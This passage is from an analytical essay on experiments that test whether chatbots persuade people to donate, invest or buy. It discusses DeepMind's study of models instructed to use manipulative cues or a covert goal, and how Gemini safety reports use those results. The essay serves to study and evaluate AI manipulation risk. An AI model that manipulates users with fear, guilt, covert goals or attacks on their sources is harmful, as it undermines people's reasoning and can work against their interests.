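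The chats may also have improved the bet itself. They were much more likely than the cards to make people concentrate their money in one fund. When that was the steady fund, more people would have had a plan that could not lose on the stated figures, and so a good reason to stake their bonus whether or not they trusted the model.

Researchers could separate opinions from payments in the policy experiments by letting every participant give to a group on either side or keep the money, and by reporting all three outcomes. Total giving would show whether people had become more willing to pay, and the split between the groups would show whether the model had moved them towards the side it argued for.

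### Why more manipulation did not bring in more donors

The researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It detected at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use them, compared with 8.8% from the model given only a covert goal. Yet the two groups had almost the same number of donors, 175 and 174. The difference in the share who gave has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the extra cues could have modestly raised or lowered that share.

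In finance, the instruction to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen an existing preference. In health, it made them more likely to strengthen a preference and also more likely to switch. But it had no detectable effect on any of the three money choices. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health conversations, so they can't tell whether the cues caused these changes in opinion.

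The two kinds of policy conversation may have been less different than the cue rates suggest. If cues appeared independently in each response, a conversation with five model responses would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with the manipulative instructions and 37% of the time without them. In practice, cues probably cluster, but many people in the covert-goal group must still have encountered one. Participants also rated the two models almost equally knowledgeable (4.36 and 4.32 out of 5), though they found the model told to use cues slightly less balanced.

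Both models also had a goal and many ordinary arguments to offer. About 70% of responses from the model told to manipulate contained none of the eight cues, so much of its influence could have come from the same ordinary arguments the other model used.

Different cues may also have opposite effects. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change towards the model's position, while attacks on an opposing group and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information were associated with more change of opinion. If these associations reflect real effects, using all the cues at once could leave the total effect about the same.

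These associations may not reflect real effects, because the researchers didn't randomise which cues the model used in a given conversation. A model might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, just as the human persuaders in Petrova and colleagues' data may have tried guilt after a refusal. The researchers also tested many associations without adjusting for the number of tests.

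Counting cues is also difficult. The model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Errors like these would make any link between cues and donations harder to find.

### Differences between countries

People in the three countries made different money choices on every subject, and all nine comparisons between pairs of countries were statistically significant. In the policy experiments, Indian participants were the most likely to donate and British participants the least. Indians were also the most likely to buy a supplement trial.

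The researchers combined the chat and card groups in these comparisons, so the results show that people in India donated more often overall, but not that the AI influenced them more. To test that, the researchers would have to calculate the difference between chat and cards in each country and compare the three differences.

The results for money differed from those for opinions. Indian participants made more commitments in policy and health even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. British and American participants differed on all three money measures, but on only two of the nine other measures.

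National character is only one of many possible explanations for the differences between countries. Some of the differences could come from the bonuses. Giving up 10% cost 30p in the UK and 30 cents in the US, which is less than 30p. The full Indian bonus of ₹180 was worth less than the British or American bonus at exchange rates, though prices in India are also lower. The policies, civic groups and funds differed too. British participants considered high-speed rail and tax on private school fees, while Indian participants considered farm subsidies and the minimum wage.

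### What the money choices can say about harm

The researchers distinguish between harm caused by the process of manipulation and harm caused by its outcome. On their account, manipulation wrongs a person by undermining her reasoning, even if it changes nothing. A harmful outcome also requires that she ends up believing or doing something against her interests.

None of the three money measures shows this second kind of harm. A donor loses part of her bonus, but she may be glad to support a cause she believes in. Someone who stakes £1 on the investment has probably made a good decision. The researchers suggest that talking with the model may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the increase in investment could have come from people understanding the offer better rather than from being manipulated.

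The supplement trial comes closest to a harmful outcome, because people could pay for a product with unpleasant side effects or an unknown safety record. The stronger supplement could still suit someone who cared more about quick relief, though, and the model did not detectably increase purchases.

The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records changes that follow a conversation, whether these came from sound arguments, manipulation or both. The covert-goal model, for example, had instructions not to deceive and still attracted as many donors as the other model.

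Experiments can't ethically cause serious harm, so any test of this kind has to use a small loss as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", and a 30p donation is far below that threshold.

Researchers can identify even a small loss if they know which option is worse, as in Greubel and colleagues' experiment with a better and a worse index fund. DeepMind's researchers could make their investment task more informative by offering some participants an investment that loses money on average. If the model still persuaded more of them to invest, it would have led them to make the worse choice.

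### How Gemini's safety reports use the results

Google DeepMind (2026) said in March that experiments like these are the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. It has defined a "critical capability level", at which a model could help someone "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in ways that lead to severe harm. It also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning.

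The first published safety results came from a smaller experiment, a study of 610 British participants covered in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For Gemini 3 Pro, the study compared 189 people who read cards with 421 who talked with a model that had a persuasive goal and could use manipulative tactics. It measured behaviour by participants' willingness to donate to a relevant cause and to sign a petition.

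Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures of opinion and behaviour, but the results were not close to the alert threshold. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour. Google DeepMind based its judgement mainly on those changes rather than on how often the model used cues, which makes sense for a threshold for severe harm.

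That study was too small to provide much evidence about donations. If about 12% of people had donated after reading the cards, as in the larger study, groups of 421 and 189 would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 8 percentage points, but the estimated increase in the larger study was only about 2.5 points. A comparison between two Gemini models would have the same problem, because any difference between them is likely to be even smaller.

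The manipulation entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) covers only changes in belief and gives no result involving money. The highest odds ratio against the non-AI baseline was 3.6, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and the model did not reach the alert threshold. Without the underlying counts, an odds ratio of 3.6 could mean, for example, that the share of people whose beliefs changed rose from 30% to 61%, or from 5% to 16%.

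The figure of 3.6 for Gemini 3 Pro is also lower than the highest odds ratio in the 10,101-person study, which was 4.76 for strengthened preferences in finance. The model card's figure must therefore come from different data or a narrower set of tasks. How far a model is from the threshold could depend a good deal on which subjects the researchers include and how persuasive they make the cards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, reports no new manipulation test. The company relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro because it judged that the newer model had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks.

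In the larger study, belief changes poorly predicted what people did with their money, which makes leaving out the money measures matter more. In the health tests, the model told to use cues made people significantly more likely to switch their preference (odds ratio 1.42) but did not detectably increase purchases. Since the critical capability level covers behaviour as well as belief, Google DeepMind would need to publish each new model's behavioural results, with counts, for outsiders to judge how close the model is to that level.

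## How the size and reality of the stake change the choice

The bonuses in these experiments are small. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, so a £1 bonus is five minutes' pay and a £4 bonus is twenty minutes' pay.

| Sum | What it was | Working time at £12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8p | Rise in the average gift, political-action study | 24 seconds |
| 21p | Rise in the average gift, Save the Children experiment | 1 minute 3 seconds |
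| £1 | The whole bonus, Save the Children experiment | 5 minutes |
| £4 | The largest bonus, political-action study | 20 minutes |
| £36 | Average raised per donor in the canvassers' real campaign | 3 hours |

A participant who gives away her whole £1 shows that the gift is worth at least five minutes' pay to her, but her limit could be £2 or £200. Keeping the £1 is slightly more informative about larger sums, because someone who won't give £1 probably won't give £100 either. However, she may just think £1 is too little to help anyone.

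Small sums matter for some purposes. A campaign that raised an extra 8p from each of a million people would collect £80,000. But anyone worried that a chatbot could persuade people to give away their savings has to extrapolate a long way from decisions about five minutes' pay. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test more demanding behaviour, such as vaccination or dieting.

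### Whether people give a smaller share of a larger sum

Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, tested whether a $1 stake is enough to change behaviour. They recruited 756 people on Mechanical Turk to play one of four games for points. Each point was worth a cent, up to $1, for half of the groups and nothing for the other half. In the dictator game, people gave a stranger 43.8% of the points when the points were worthless and 33.2% when they were worth money. Behaviour differed little or not at all in the other three games.

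A larger British experiment found no such effect at £1. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people on Prolific to divide £1 with a stranger. They told participants, at random, that everyone would be paid, that one in ten would be, or that the payment was hypothetical. They later repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people.

| How participants were paid | Average share of £1 given | Average share of £5 given |
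|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid | about 42% | 31.4% |
| One in ten paid | about 42% | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | about 42% | 41.1% |

When the stake was £5, people who expected to be paid for certain gave about 10 percentage points less than those in the hypothetical group. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that people may treat £1 as too small to matter, even when the money is real.

The comparison between £1 and £5 is weaker than the comparisons within each column. The two experiments took place four years apart, the second group was older (45 on average, against 32), and only the first group had done other tasks beforehand. Still, giving hardly changed in the hypothetical and one-in-ten groups, so the money probably explains at least part of the drop in the top row.

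It is less clear why a $1 stake changed people's choices in 2012 but a £1 stake did not in 2021. One possible reason is that Amir and colleagues admitted only people who had correctly answered questions about how they would be paid. In the British experiment, many people in the hypothetical group may have thought they were playing for real money, which would make the groups look alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same wording produced a difference at £5.

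*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled experiments that varied the size of a real stake. Across 18 results from dictator games, the share people gave was 0.14 standard deviations smaller when the stake was larger (interval 0.02 to 0.27). If individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that is about 3.5 points. In the typical experiment, though, the high stake was only 4.5 times the low one, and the median high stake was $20.

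The effect seemed to grow with the gap between the stakes. By the researchers' formula, a hundredfold increase, such as from £1 to £100, would lower gifts by 0.44 standard deviations, or about 11 points on the same assumption. I would not rely on that figure, because only two of the 18 results came from a hundredfold gap. Both were from one experiment in Bangladesh with 45 people in each comparison, and they differed widely (1.10 and −0.10 standard deviations). The trend was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test.

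The same sum is also a bigger stake for some people than for others. One experiment in the meta-analysis offered $1, $5 or $10 to people in the United States and India. Larger stakes made no difference to the Americans' shares (0.00 standard deviations) but lowered the Indians' shares by 0.32 standard deviations. Ten dollars is worth many more hours of work in India, which could explain the difference.

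In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) found that people offered a smaller share as the amount rose from about $1 to $10,000. Larney and colleagues did not include this study among the real-money experiments they pooled.

### One conversation, four sizes of bonus

All of this evidence is about how generous people are, not how much a conversation changes their generosity. If a larger stake lowers gifts by 5 points in both the persuaded and control groups, the treatment effect stays the same. To find out whether the effect depends on the stake, researchers have to vary both the bonus and the conversation in the same experiment.

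In their 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The persuasive conversations raised the average donation by 8p overall and by 12p among people with a £2 or £4 bonus, so the effect in pounds was larger when people had more to give.

The conversations probably raised gifts by a smaller share of the bonus in the two groups with larger bonuses. In those groups, where the average bonus was £3, gifts rose by 12p, or 4% of the bonus. The overall effect was 4.9% of the bonus, which averaged about £1.88. If the effect had been 4.9% at every bonus size, gifts would have risen by about 9p overall and 15p in the two larger-bonus groups.

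These invented figures show how the two measures can point in different directions.

| What the conversation adds to the average gift | With a £1 bonus | With a £4 bonus | Effect in pence | Effect as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same share | 10p (10%) | 40p (10%) | Rises | Stays the same |
| The same amount | 10p (10%) | 10p (2.5%) | Stays the same | Falls |
| Something in between | 10p (10%) | 20p (5%) | Rises | Falls |

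The political-action results look most like the bottom row, but the evidence is weak. The margin of error on the 12p could be as large as 7p, so a constant share of 4.9% would also fit.

These two patterns lead to very different predictions outside the range of bonuses that researchers have tested. With a £100 bonus, the same-share pattern predicts an extra £10, while the same-amount pattern predicts an extra 10p. An experiment with bonuses of up to £4 can't show which is closer. It is also better for a study to report both measures, so that readers don't have to rely on the researchers' choice between them.

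### Money just received and money earned

People may give away a £1 bonus more easily than £1 of wages, even though both buy the same things. Someone who signed up to earn £3 and then learns that she has an extra £1 can donate the extra £1 and still keep the £3 she expected. If the £1 came out of her £3, she would be giving away pay for work she had already done.

In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some participants earn their stake in a quiz before dividing it with a stranger. Most participants who had earned the money gave nothing, while most who had simply received it gave something. The size of the stake seemed to matter much less. Larney and colleagues calculate that raising the unearned stake from $10 to $40 in that experiment lowered the share given by only 0.11 standard deviations, though with 52 people the estimate is very imprecise.

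*Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, a later meta-analysis by Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022), also found that people give more when they haven't earned the money and when the recipient is a charity. The chatbot donation experiments usually have both features. Their participants can give a charity a bonus that they did no separate work for, so their average gifts probably overstate what people would give out of their wages.

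In the £97 experiment, Maier and colleagues told the advisors that the decision-maker had "earned the opportunity" to enter the lottery. But the entry came with taking part in the study, so it was still closer to a windfall than to a wage.

People also leave the recipient more money when it seems to belong to the recipient at the start. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments in which the recipient starts with the money and the participant decides how much to take. Participants left the recipient 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% when they started with it themselves and decided how much to give, even though the possible final splits were the same. The gap was wider when participants had earned the money or when the recipient was a charity.

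That 8-percentage-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point effect of the political conversations. Two studies could report quite different levels of giving because one wrote "your £1 bonus" and the other wrote "£1 to be divided", though the wording doesn't bias a comparison between groups that see the same screen.

None of the studies covered here tested whether a chatbot's effect shrinks when participants earn the money. It might shrink if people defend their wages more firmly against persuasion, or grow because people who have to think harder about giving may pay more attention to the arguments. A researcher could test this by having a random half of the participants do five minutes of transcription for the same £1 that the other half get without working.

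### A small chance of a large sum

Lotteries let researchers offer larger sums without paying everyone. The expected value is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, so a one-in-ten chance of £10 is worth £1. If Maier and colleagues paid one £97 prize among the 423 people who made a decision (an assumption for illustration only), each entry was worth about 23p. Someone who chose to give £30 would give up about 7p on average, or 21 seconds' pay.

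Standard economic theory predicts that a participant's chance of winning a lottery won't change how much of the prize she chooses to give, so it doesn't imply that a £97 lottery is equivalent to a 23p experiment. Let *p* be the chance of winning and *V*(*g*) the value she places on winning and giving *g*, counting both what she keeps and the good her gift does. Before the draw, her choice is worth *p* × *V*(*g*), plus something that does not depend on *g*. Changing *p* multiplies *p* × *V*(*g*) by the same number for every possible gift, so the best gift stays the same. By this reasoning, she should give the same amount from a £10 prize whether she has a one-in-ten chance of winning it or is certain to receive it.

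The reasoning fails if part of the reward comes immediately. A participant may enjoy choosing a generous amount whether or not she wins. If that enjoyment is *H*(*g*), her choice is worth *p* × *V*(*g*) + *H*(*g*), and *H*(*g*) counts for more as *p* shrinks, because she still gets the enjoyment but is less likely to have to pay. At *p* = 0 the choice is hypothetical and its value is *H*(*g*) alone.

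In *Shall we pay all?*, Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018) compared these kinds of payment in a Montpellier laboratory, with 40 people dividing money in each group.

| Payment | Expected value | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| €10 for certain | €10 | 27% |
| One-in-ten chance of €10 | €1 | 26% |
| One-in-ten chance of €100 | €10 | 26.6% |
| Hypothetical €10 | €0 | 37% |

People treated all three real payments much alike, as the simple theory predicts. The hypothetical group responded differently, but Clot and colleagues added it later, at a referee's suggestion, so its members were not randomly assigned alongside the others.

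In the British £5 experiment, by contrast, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, about the same as the hypothetical group and 11 points more than people whose payment was certain. We would expect this if the immediate feeling of generosity matters.

These results conflict less than they seem to. With 40 people per group, the French comparison has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a one-in-ten lottery could have raised giving by up to 8 points without the researchers noticing. The British estimate is also imprecise, and a true increase of about 7 points would fit both experiments. However, Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments with students in which lotteries and guaranteed payments led to similar giving.

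A lottery is therefore a reasonable way to compare two conversations if both groups face the same odds, but it is a poor measure of how much people would give from money they were sure to receive. If people treat lottery choices as partly hypothetical, a persuasive chat could inflate those choices just as it can inflate hypothetical answers.

### Real stakes and believed stakes

A participant may sacrifice money for a charity that doesn't exist, or treat a real payment as pretend because she doesn't trust the researchers.

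In a further experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that instructions were a surprisingly poor way to control people's beliefs about payment. They gave 299 people one of three descriptions of a £5 decision that involved no real money, then asked how likely it was that someone would be paid.

| Description of the payment | Average stated chance of real payment | Share who expected no real payment |
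|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% |
| The payment is "hypothetical" | 30% | under 30% |
| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% |

All but four people passed an attention check, so carelessness doesn't explain the confusion. Those who felt sure the payment was real gave less than the others, but they were too few (18 to 24, depending on the definition) for the difference to be significant.

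Asking about payment may have changed what people gave. The group that read "hypothetical" gave £1.64 on average, while the hypothetical group a few weeks earlier, which was not asked the question, gave £2.05. The groups were made up of different people, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a good reason to ask about beliefs after the donation rather than before.

Truthful reassurance has limits too. Maier and colleagues promised no deception, but many participants still doubted that their human advisor was human. These participants may have fully trusted the lottery and doubted only the chat. But if a promise doesn't convince people about one part of a study, researchers shouldn't assume that it convinces them about another.

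*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used invented non-profits, which allowed more control because an invented group has no reputation from outside the study and can fit either side of any policy. With a real charity, some participants would already be donors and others would already dislike it.

Using a fictitious group also has an ethical advantage, because no political organisation profits from the manipulation. If the researchers return the bonus afterwards, participants lose only their time. In this study, the researchers debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding.

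The main scientific risk is that participants don't believe what they are told about the donation. The researchers prohibited them from leaving the browser window, to stop them from looking up the non-profits, and this might have made some of them suspicious. Suspicious participants might give freely because they think the money is pretend, or keep everything because they don't trust the recipient. If the chat makes people more or less suspicious than the information cards do, the difference in donations will partly reflect suspicion.

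An unknown charity can also make persuasion look weaker than it is. Someone who now supports the policy may still refuse to donate to an organisation she has never heard of, though she might have given the same amount to a familiar one.

Deceiving participants also creates a problem for other researchers. People on sites such as Prolific take part in many studies, and someone who learns in a debriefing that one charity was invented has reason to doubt the next. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting them to a later experiment. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. These results give qualified support to the rule against deception that most experimental economists follow.

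Naming a real charity and then not delivering the money seems harder to defend than inventing one. It damages trust as much, gives researchers less control, and withholds money that participants chose to send to people in need. For an ordinary fundraising experiment, where a successful appeal does some good, paying the charity is cheap and solves the problem. The argument for inventing a charity is strongest when the model has instructions to mislead people.

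### Whether small gifts predict giving outside the study

The evidence on whether experimental gifts predict ordinary ones is mixed. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, compared how the same people gave in a donation experiment and in a real decision about charitable giving. People were more generous in the experiment, but those who gave more there also tended to give more outside it. However, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, found that behaviour in games such as the dictator game poorly explained how the same people behaved in the field or had behaved in the past.

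Even a strong link of this kind would show only that people who give more in a study also tend to be more generous outside it. The chatbot studies test whether a conversation changes behaviour, and a conversation could still raise gifts during the study without changing anything afterwards.

The follow-up to the Save the Children experiment comes closest to testing whether the effect carries over to people's own money, and it found no detectable effect after four and a half months. But it offered participants another £1 bonus from the same researchers, so it measured only how long the effect lasted within the study.

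A charity could give each group its own donation link and count the gifts that arrive over the following months, but few people would use the links. If 1% of the control group donated and a conversation raised that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

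## When too many people give nothing or everything

Someone with a £1 bonus can give any amount from nothing to £1. If a chatbot makes a reluctant participant slightly more willing to give but she still keeps the whole bonus, the researchers record no change. This is a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when a participant who would already have given the full £1 becomes willing to give £3, because the researchers still record £1. Either effect can make a persuasive chatbot appear to have little effect.

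### Where gifts pile up

In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred dictator-game experiments. People gave about 28% of the money on average, but about 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

Umer and colleagues found that people give more when the recipient is a charity, so fewer give nothing and more give everything. In the 2023 experiment that let people take money from a charity, the most common choice was to give it the whole sum.

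The cluster of gifts at exactly half can also hide small changes. A participant whose preferred gift rises from 50p to 54p will probably still enter 50p. If people chose only between nothing, half and all, an average rise of 5 points would mean that 10% of them had moved up one step and the rest had not changed their gift.

### Two studies with nearly the same share of givers

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reported two experiments on written appeals, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts, one for each of six real cancer research charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to somebody else's.

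In the first experiment, the human writers were students trained in behavioural science. A post by the model received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for a post by a person. In the second, the writers were ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes, and the averages were 13.3% for the model and 10.5% for people. Both differences were statistically significant, but they amount to 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent. Posts tailored to the reader received more than generic ones only in the second experiment (13.7% against 11.1%).

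Everyone saw both kinds of post, so these results show which charities attracted the money but not whether people would have given more in total if the model had written all six.

Total donations had little room to rise. In the second experiment, 77.3% of participants gave something, and the average gift, counting people who gave nothing, was 71% of the bonus. Those who gave must therefore have donated about 92% of their 10 cents on average. In the first experiment, 90% gave something and the average gift was about 81%.

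The spread of the gifts in the second experiment also suggests that many participants gave nothing or everything. With an average gift of 7.1 cents, the standard deviation can't be larger than about 4.5 cents, and it reaches that only if everyone gives all or nothing. The actual standard deviation was 4.2 cents. By my calculation, between 40% and two-thirds of participants gave away the whole bonus.

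Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a larger bonus of £1.50. They first asked people in writing-related jobs to write advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), some with help from an AI writing assistant. They tested whether using the assistant in Spanish, where it performed worse, would discourage bilingual writers from using it in English. It apparently did, since writers who started in Spanish asked the assistant to generate English text 10 times in all, compared with 28 times for those who started in English.

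The researchers then tested the advertisements on 720 US residents, in nine groups of 80. Each person read one text and divided the £1.50 between themselves and the WWF. One group read the charity's mission statement. The others read advertisements in English or Spanish by people alone, by the model alone, or by people who had used the assistant in their first or second language task.

Average donations did not differ detectably between the groups. The only group that stood out had read English advertisements written by people without AI. In that group, 25 of 80 people gave nothing, compared with 13 of the 80 who read the mission statement (p = 0.026). With nine groups there are 36 possible pairs, so one result like this could easily be chance.

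The groups were also too small to rule out useful effects. The researchers' comparison of men and women implies that individual gifts had a standard deviation of about 54p, so the difference between two groups of 80 has a margin of error of about 17p, or 11% of the bonus.

People who thought an AI had written the text were almost 50% more likely to give nothing. The link between suspecting an AI and giving less was strongest among Spanish-speaking women, who gave 73p on average if they suspected an AI and 94p if they didn't. But the researchers asked who people thought had written the text only after the donation, and people couldn't reliably tell. Some who kept their money may have decided afterwards that the text was by an AI because it made them more comfortable with not giving.

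The paper reports that 568 participants donated £0.72 on average, for a total of £518. The £0.72 is the average over all participants, including those who gave nothing, and the 568 who gave averaged £0.91. At £0.72 each, 568 gifts would total only £409, and it would take about 720 to reach £518.

| | Written appeals, second experiment | Co-written advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 10 cents | £1.50 |
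| Share who gave | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Average gift, everyone | 71% of the bonus | 48% of the bonus |
| Average gift among givers | 92% of the bonus | 61% of the bonus |

The same share of participants gave at baseline in these two studies, but most givers in the first had almost nothing left to give, while givers in the second still had plenty. The share who gave is therefore not enough to compare the two baselines.

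### The same shift in three populations

Suppose each participant has a preferred gift, measured as a percentage of the bonus, which can lie outside the range on the screen. A participant whose preferred gift is −30 would give nothing until it rose by more than 30 points. A participant whose preferred gift is 140 would give more than the whole bonus if she could. Each participant enters the amount closest to her preferred gift that the screen allows.

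Now suppose that a chat raises everyone's preferred gift by 10 points. Someone who goes from −30 to −20 still gives nothing, and someone who goes from 140 to 150 still gives everything. The researchers see the full change only in someone who goes from, say, 40 to 50. For a small shift, the recorded effect on the average gift is therefore roughly

recorded effect = shift × share of people whose preferred gift is between the limits.

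The table applies this to three real baselines, assuming that preferred gifts follow a bell curve. The middle population has a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 58, which reproduce the co-written advertisement study. The population near the ceiling has a mean of 196 and a standard deviation of 263, which reproduce the second written-appeals experiment. The population near the floor is based on the people who read information cards in Google DeepMind's policy experiments, 12.1% of whom gave something. The amounts they gave are unpublished, so I assumed the middle population's standard deviation.

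| | Near the floor | In the middle | Near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing before the shift | 88% | 21% | 23% |
| Give everything before the shift | under 1% | 18% | 64% |
| Average gift before | 3.4% | 47.9% | 71.0% |
| Average gift after | 4.8% | 54.0% | 72.3% |
| Recorded effect on the average gift | 1.4 pp | 6.1 pp | 1.3 pp |
| Rise in the share who give | 3.8 pp | 4.6 pp | 1.1 pp |
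| Odds ratio for giving | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.07 |

The chat influenced everyone equally, but a reader comparing the three average effects would conclude that it was more than four times as persuasive in the middle population.

Ten points is a different sum of money in each study, and only one cent in the study where gifts are near the ceiling. The effect there is small mainly because most gifts have little room to rise. Even if the chat raised everyone's preferred gift by 10 cents, the entire bonus, the average gift would rise by only about 1.1 cents.

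A floor effect weakens a study less than the table suggests, because gifts vary very little when nearly everyone gives nothing, which makes a small effect easier to detect. On these figures, researchers would need about twice as many participants near the floor as in the middle to detect the same 10-point shift. Near the ceiling they would need about 30 times as many, because gifts vary a lot when people are split between giving everything and giving nothing.

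### How the better model can depend on the bonus

A shift that is the same for everyone can't change which of two models ranks higher in a given population. But real models may influence different people, and then the ranking can change.

In a hypothetical experiment with a £1 bonus, some participants are reluctant and would normally give nothing, while the rest are generous and would normally give 80p. Model A gets each reluctant person to give 20p but has no effect on generous people. Model B has no effect on reluctant people but makes each generous person want to give 60p more, of which they can give only 20p before reaching the £1 limit.

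| Participants and bonus | Effect of Model A on the average gift | Effect of Model B on the average gift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% reluctant, 40% generous, £1 bonus | 12p | 8p |
| 60% reluctant, 40% generous, £2 bonus | 12p | 24p |
| 20% reluctant, 80% generous, £1 bonus | 4p | 16p |

Model A ranks higher in the first row and lower in the other two. The example assumes that people have a fixed sum in mind whatever the bonus. That is only partly true, but the ranking could change even without that assumption.

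Studies that recruit from the same website can still have different populations. In the co-written advertisement study, 85% of women gave something, with an average gift of 83p, compared with 70% of men, with an average gift of 56p. A sample with more women would therefore start closer to the ceiling.

Claude's advantage over the canvassers came mostly from larger gifts. This kind of advantage would shrink first if participants were already giving nearly all of their bonus.

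### Choosing an analysis

The simplest analysis compares the average gift in each group, counting people who gave nothing as zero. Random assignment makes this comparison fair however the gifts are distributed, and a fundraiser can use it to see how much extra money came in. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of it in the political-action study, adjusting for prior support and the size of the bonus. Its weakness is that the result describes the chatbot's effect in one population with one bonus, as the three effects of 1.4, 6.1 and 1.3 points show.

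An odds ratio for giving anything doesn't correct for this any better. In the example, the odds ratio is almost the same near the floor (1.38) as in the middle (1.36), even though the chat raised the average gift far more in the middle. An odds ratio also misses any change in how much people give if they were already giving.

A Tobit model tries to recover the shift in preferred gifts. It uses the same idea as the worked example:

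*y* = *α* + *βT* + *ε*

Here *y* is the preferred gift, *T* is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group, and *ε* is each person's own deviation, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. With a bonus of *B*, the recorded gift *g* is:

- *g* = 0 if *y* is zero or less
- *g* = *y* if *y* is between 0 and *B*
- *g* = *B* if *y* is *B* or more

The software finds the values of *α*, *β* and *σ* that make the recorded gifts most likely. For people who gave nothing, it uses the probability that *y* is zero or less, which is Φ(−(*α* + *βT*)/*σ*), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. For people who gave everything, it uses the probability that *y* is at least *B*, which is Φ((*α* + *βT* − *B*)/*σ*). For everyone else, it uses the height of the bell curve for *y* at the amount given. The treatment effect on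 preferred gifts is *β*, which would be 10 points in all three populations above.

That is impressive if the model's assumptions hold, but they are strong. Preferred gifts must follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with so many people giving exactly half. The chat must also affect whether people give and how much they give through the same shift in preferred gifts. Near the maximum gift, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed curve. For the written-appeals experiment, the model estimates an average preferred gift of about 20 cents, although nobody could give more than 10, and a different curve would produce a different estimate.

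As Engel points out, a Tobit model also assumes that some people would want to take money if they could. Some people do take money when the recipients are strangers. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed Engel's data and found the results robust with one important exception. They found that letting people take money had a substantial effect, whereas Engel had found no significant effect. The assumption is less clearly suited to charities. In the 2023 experiment, people's gifts to a charity hardly changed when they could also take from it, so many people who keep their bonus may want to give nothing.

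A two-part model, also called a hurdle model, doesn't assume a single shift. The first part estimates the share of people who give, *P*, and the second estimates the average gift among givers, *M*. The average over everyone is *P* × *M*. In the co-written advertisement study, that is 78.9% × 91p, or 72p. The model is useful when a chatbot gets more people to give but doesn't raise the average gift among givers, or the reverse. It doesn't account for the ceiling on gifts unless the researchers add an upper limit to the second part.

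I would use the difference in average gifts as the main result, and report how many people in each group gave nothing, something in between, and everything, so readers can see how much room there was for gifts to rise or fall. A Tobit estimate is a reasonable extra, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

### Comparing only the people who gave

The second part of a two-part model compares only givers, who may be different people in the two groups. This can make a successful chat look harmful. Suppose 40 of 100 people give 60p each after a control conversation. After a persuasive chat, 40 of 100 still give 60p each, and another 20, who would otherwise have kept everything, give 15p each. The average gift among givers falls from 60p to 45p, although total donations rise from £24 to £27.

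The average across everyone rises from 24p to 27p, but the average among givers falls from 60p to 45p. A researcher who looked only at givers would report that the chat made people give 15p less on average, even though it did not reduce anyone's giving.

Researchers can sometimes work out a range for the effect on people who would have given anyway, if they assume that the chat never puts anyone off giving. Under that assumption, 40 of the 60 givers in the example's persuaded group would have given without the chat, but nobody knows which 40. If they are the most generous 40, their average is 60p and the chat had no effect on them. If they are the least generous 40, their average is 37.5p and the chat lowered their gifts by 22.5p. The true effect lies somewhere in that range, which is not very informative.

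Leaving out non-givers is less of a problem when the same people see every version. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports a check that leaves them out, in which the model's posts received 52.7% of what donors gave in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. Each donor had seen three posts by the model and three by people, so the check compares posts seen by the same donors.

### Giving people more room

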